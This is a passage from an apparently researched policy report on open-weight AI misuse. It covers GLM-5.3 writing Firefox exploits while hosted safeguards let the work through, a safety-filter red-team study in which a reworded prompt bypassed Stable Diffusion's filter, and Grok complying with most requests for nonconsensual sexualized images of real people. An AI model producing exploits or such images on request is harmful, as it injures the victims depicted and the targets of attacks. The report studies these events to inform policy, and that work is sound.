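Several companies, including Z.ai, ran GLM-5.3 for the experiment, and none of their safeguards blocked a request. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and a real attacker could do the same. Even if the companies' classifiers had blocked the work, an attacker could have rented hardware and run the weights privately.

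The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 more on it. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published its weights a few days later.

Le Fil IA reported that Anthropic got a very different result, with a smaller version of GLM-5.3 putting together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. The two findings may not conflict. In tests such as ExploitBench, the model is given an old copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine, a known flaw and the fix for it, whereas Epoch's researchers were trying to break into the current browser. If Anthropic's test was of the first kind, the $20.40 attack was a much easier task than the one Epoch's researchers attempted.

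The Firefox result also points to a drawback of giving defenders a head start. Programmes like Glasswing lead to many more fixes, and every published fix is a clue for attackers until users install it. This mattered less when few attackers had the skill to use the clues. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers release updates faster and keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which is too slow if an attacker needs less than two days.

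### The October disclosures and the search for harm

In October, researchers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that people began calling the month "Black October" after disclosures such as PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, where many companies keep their code. Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency response teams were strained.

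A disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the people who could repair it, not that anyone used it in an attack. A surge in disclosures may therefore be a sign that defenders are using AI well. The repairs still take time and money, and organizations that install them late are exposed. We also can't tell from the number of disclosures which models people used to find the flaws. Anthropic's partners had already found thousands with Mythos Preview, so open-weight models may not have played a large part.

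At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion in a theft. Lambert mentions the theft but cautions that the industry has a long history of such losses. The Record reported in November that the FBI held North Korea responsible (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The thieves had hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance itself. The Jerusalem Post quoted the security executive Ori Segal, who thought the other steps had needed no AI.

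The table separates the harm in the best-documented cases of 2026 from the evidence that an open-weight model caused it.

| Event | Harm | Known role of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies by one hacker | Real | None; the hacker used hosted Claude and GPT models |
| Breach of Hugging Face in July | Real | None in the attack; OpenAI's own models carried it out |
| Disclosures in October | Cost of repairs, and exposure until users install them | None established |
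| Theft from Binance | About $6.3 billion | None established |
| Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox | None; it was an experiment | GLM-5.3 wrote the attacks |

When investigators could identify the models used in a real break-in, those models were closed. This is probably due partly to attackers' choices and partly to which models investigators can trace. Anthropic and OpenAI can sometimes use their logs to trace an attack to an account, but a criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private computers leaves no such record. The victim may suspect an AI agent was involved but will have trouble proving which one.

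According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert had given no example of such an attack by October 30 either.

### Whether an open-weight Mythos would have been "fine"

In early October, Lambert argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Lambert thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. The argument rests on GLM-5.3, which had reached roughly the same ability as Mythos and which anyone could download, yet little seemed to have happened. Lambert regarded the warnings about open-weight models as a testable prediction and expected it to prove wrong.

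Lambert quotes Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The blogger thezvi expected "chaos", because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert considers thezvi's prediction more reasonable and thinks some chaos did follow, though so far only for people who run large digital products.

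By October 30, after the disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it". "Fine" no longer seemed the right word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. Lambert also noted that a flaw is only one part of an attack. For instance, to use Epoch's Firefox exploit, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a page containing it.

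The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are evidence against the most extreme warnings. If the weights had allowed criminals to shut down hospitals and power grids across a country, people would have noticed, even without knowing which model the criminals had used. They are much weaker evidence about less visible crime. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe feared that criminals would run teams of AI agents on private computers and direct them through each stage of a break-in. Fraud, theft and extortion might then rise steadily, but the increase could take many months to appear in crime figures. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of open-weight models from that of hosted ones.

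A more basic weakness of Lambert's comparison is that it uses GLM-5.3 in late August as a stand-in for Mythos in April. By late August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for 20 weeks and had found thousands of serious flaws, and organizations everywhere had heard the warnings. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model at the same time as defenders, with nearly all those flaws still open. The calm in September might therefore show either that restriction worked or that it was never needed. Telling which would require knowing how many of the flaws developers had repaired by August and how many of the rest attackers could have found, and neither figure is public.

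The same uncertainty affects the argument that restriction is futile. An article in Lawfare during the suspension of Fable called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", and predicted that everyone would eventually have a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The article is probably right about the trend, but a five-month delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair the most important software. The delay is also longer for attackers limited to home computers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-center chips, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for home computers took up to a year to match the best ones.

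The value of the delay depends largely on who can use the restricted model during it. The organizations that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing in June had less than three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Individual researchers could not apply for a Mythos model with fewer blocks until October 6, although attackers had been able since August to download a model that writes exploits.

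## Image generators: removable filters, sexual abuse imagery and limits on users

Open-weight image generators have been good enough to misuse since August 2022, when Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Anyone with a good home computer could then turn a written description into a realistic picture, including one of a real person. Biological attacks using open-weight models are still mostly a forecast, and hacking with them is hard to trace. But sexual images of people who did not consent to them are already common, so there is more evidence about what reduces the harm.

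### A filter that users could switch off

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that checked each finished image. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how the filter worked from its published code. The filter used CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and phrases into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a phrase that describes it. The filter compared each image with 17 stored concepts and blacked out any that came too close to one of them. It was stricter with images that resembled any of three further concepts.

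The developers had published these concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues tried words until the numbers matched, and recovered 15 of the 17 exactly. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three extra concepts stood for depictions of children. The filter therefore did not screen for violence or gore, even when the victim was a child. It was also unreliable on nudity, since one reworded request produced explicit images that got past it about half the time. It also blocked some harmless images. It stopped 8 of 15 attempts at a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden.

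Users ran the code themselves and could leave the filter out, so a perfect filter would not have helped much more. The developers had added the filter only three days before the public release. Rando and colleagues thought choosing the training images carefully would probably prevent far more misuse than any filter on the output.

### What was in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,000 entries that it suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organizations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled the list, withdrew it, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

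Cleaning the list stops it from leading people to real abuse images. It does less to stop a model from producing new ones, because a model that has learned what children and naked adults look like may be able to combine the two. A developer who wants to prevent this has to remove most of the adult nudity as well.

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, users complained about the results, and the company loosened it within weeks for version 2.1. Anyone who wanted sexual images could keep using the older version or train the new one further. Data filtering is weaker here than in the biology experiments by O'Brien and colleagues because nude photographs are free and plentiful, while the material missing from those experiments was expensive and took experts to assemble.

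### Counting Grok's images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on the social network X. A user can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears publicly in the same conversation. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photo, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else, whereas Grok combined all four steps.

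xAI introduced the image-editing feature in December 2025. Interest exploded on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had made about 312,000 images in the previous nine days, but it made over 4.4 million in the nine that followed, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Three groups estimated how many were sexual. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, covers mainly the days before the peak.

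| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 chosen at random from December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children, including those in swimwear | 65% |

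Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The share they found implies about 1.8 million sexual images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, multiplied the share it found by the total number of images and got just over three million. The figures differ mostly because the groups used different definitions. None of the three groups could check consent, so their figures will include some pictures of people who asked for them.

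The center also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total over the 11 days. Because the sample contained so few cases, the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, and errors in judging age could widen that range.

### Whether the paywall or the refusals worked

Around January 9, X responded by restricting access, limiting image generation through Grok's public account to paying users. Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that critics called this paywall "insulting" and "not effective". On January 14, X also restricted what the system would produce, announcing that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, whoever asked.

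The paywall significantly reduced the number of images, and the share made by verified users rose from 22% to virtually all. AI Forensics found that the share showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by January 13 or 14.

Suppose Grok had been making 100 images an hour, 50 of them of people in minimal attire. If paying users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have left 22 images an hour, 11 of them of people in minimal attire. Cutting the share of such images to 10% would then have left about two. On these assumptions, each change would have removed about four-fifths of the remaining images of people in minimal attire.

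Most of the second reduction came before the rule was announced, so it is hard to attribute the reduction to the rule. AI Forensics took the early fall as a sign that X had already added some safeguards. Paying users may also have wanted different pictures, or the craze may have been fading. Without a comparison group, the data can't separate these explanations.

Reuters provided better evidence that refusals matter. After X had announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters asked Grok for sexualized images, often telling it that the person had not consented. According to Malwarebytes, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 five days later. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical requests. Those companies had not vetted their users, so the systems differed in what they would produce. The reporters were not skilled attackers, but AI Forensics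 found that Grok's users had not needed skill either, because simple, direct requests had been enough.

X's new limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On X, Grok mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

To measure the abuse that remained after the limits, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27 and examined 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 as sexualized images of a real person, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3%. This can't be compared with the 53% from December, which counted anyone in minimal attire, and the researchers had no data from before the limits. Still, abuse continued every day among users who were supposed to be paying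 subscribers.

Many of the requests were for small changes to clothing or pose that could look innocent on their own. A filter that only searches for explicit words will miss them, so filters have to consider the original photo, the request and the result together.

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the total. If X had banned every user after the first confirmed case, and none had returned under another name, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The true share from repeat users is probably higher, because the sample missed many conversations. A paywall could make such bans easier to enforce, since a returning user would need another way to pay. But banning users after their first case would not protect the first victim. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in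 the center's sample were still accessible on January 15, and that others remained available through direct links after X had removed the posts.

### What regulators found

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12. Most other governments opened investigations, which took much longer than the abuse took to spread. *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported Canada's finding in June. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case in January but by mid-October was only beginning to decide whether X had met its legal duties, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026).

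The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. These failures suggest a lack of effort, since competitors had already shown that a public chatbot could refuse requests for sexual abuse imagery.

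### Why the balance differs from hacking and biology

Withholding a better model gains defenders little time here, because open-weight models much older than the best image generators of 2026 can already undress a classmate in a photo. By the marginal-risk test, a new model's quality therefore adds less risk than its convenience and audience. At its peak in 2023, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos collected over years. Grok posted more sexualized images than that on an average day of the January surge, though videos take more work than pictures.

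The harm from sexual images of real people also grows with the number of victims. A classifier that stops 90% of these images spares roughly 90% of the victims. The same rate may be inadequate against biological attacks, because one successful jailbreak could be enough for an attack that kills thousands. An imperfect safeguard is therefore much more useful against sexual images, although the remaining victims are still harmed. The Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026) quotes a middle-school student who said that pupils were "scared" to come to school after such images of classmates had circulated.

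Few people have a good reason to make these images. Developers consider vetting security testers and vaccine researchers because they need exploits or need to grow viruses, but hardly any profession needs sexual pictures of strangers. In Fontana and colleagues' data, only 57 of the 1,526 requests came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. A host can therefore set its classifier very strictly and lose little, even if it blocks some harmless swimwear pictures. Ordinary users have no legitimate reason at all to request sexual images of children.

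All three differences favor filtering over vetting on hosted services. They also make open weights a harder problem, because models capable enough to cause the harm are already on people's computers.

### Downloadable tools and the laws against them

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-made videos of child abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It counts only what its analysts find or receive, so the increase may partly reflect where they looked, but an increase this large must mostly be real. The foundation also found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's separate app, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

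Much of the supply consists of small add-ons that adapt an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found almost 35,000 of these in 2025, mostly on the sharing site Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Civitai banned models of real people that May. The news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face within two months of the ban.

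The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. This could help victims a great deal, because reporting has often failed them. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which researchers reported some images to X as nonconsensual nudity and others as copyright violations. X promptly removed the second group but had removed none of the first after three weeks. But the deadline doesn't stop people from making the images. Fontana and colleagues also cite a study of three forums in which a new American law did not reduce activity.

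A European Union ban on nudification systems took effect in the first days of December 2026, and it is too early to judge the results. In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Targeted and Ignored* that such a ban should also cover the misuse of open-weight models and the "gateway" sites that direct visitors to the tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography. That figure includes search results for content that may have been deleted or never existed. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, and gateway pages for 22.

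Most of these sites are small and often based abroad, so the strictest European rules do not reach them. Shultz and colleagues therefore want to impose duties on the companies the sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers and web hosts. They also want search engines to remove all results from sites that authorities have seized. Such rules could cut off a business that sells nudified images, but they would not affect someone who runs a downloaded model at home and sends the picture to a classmate.
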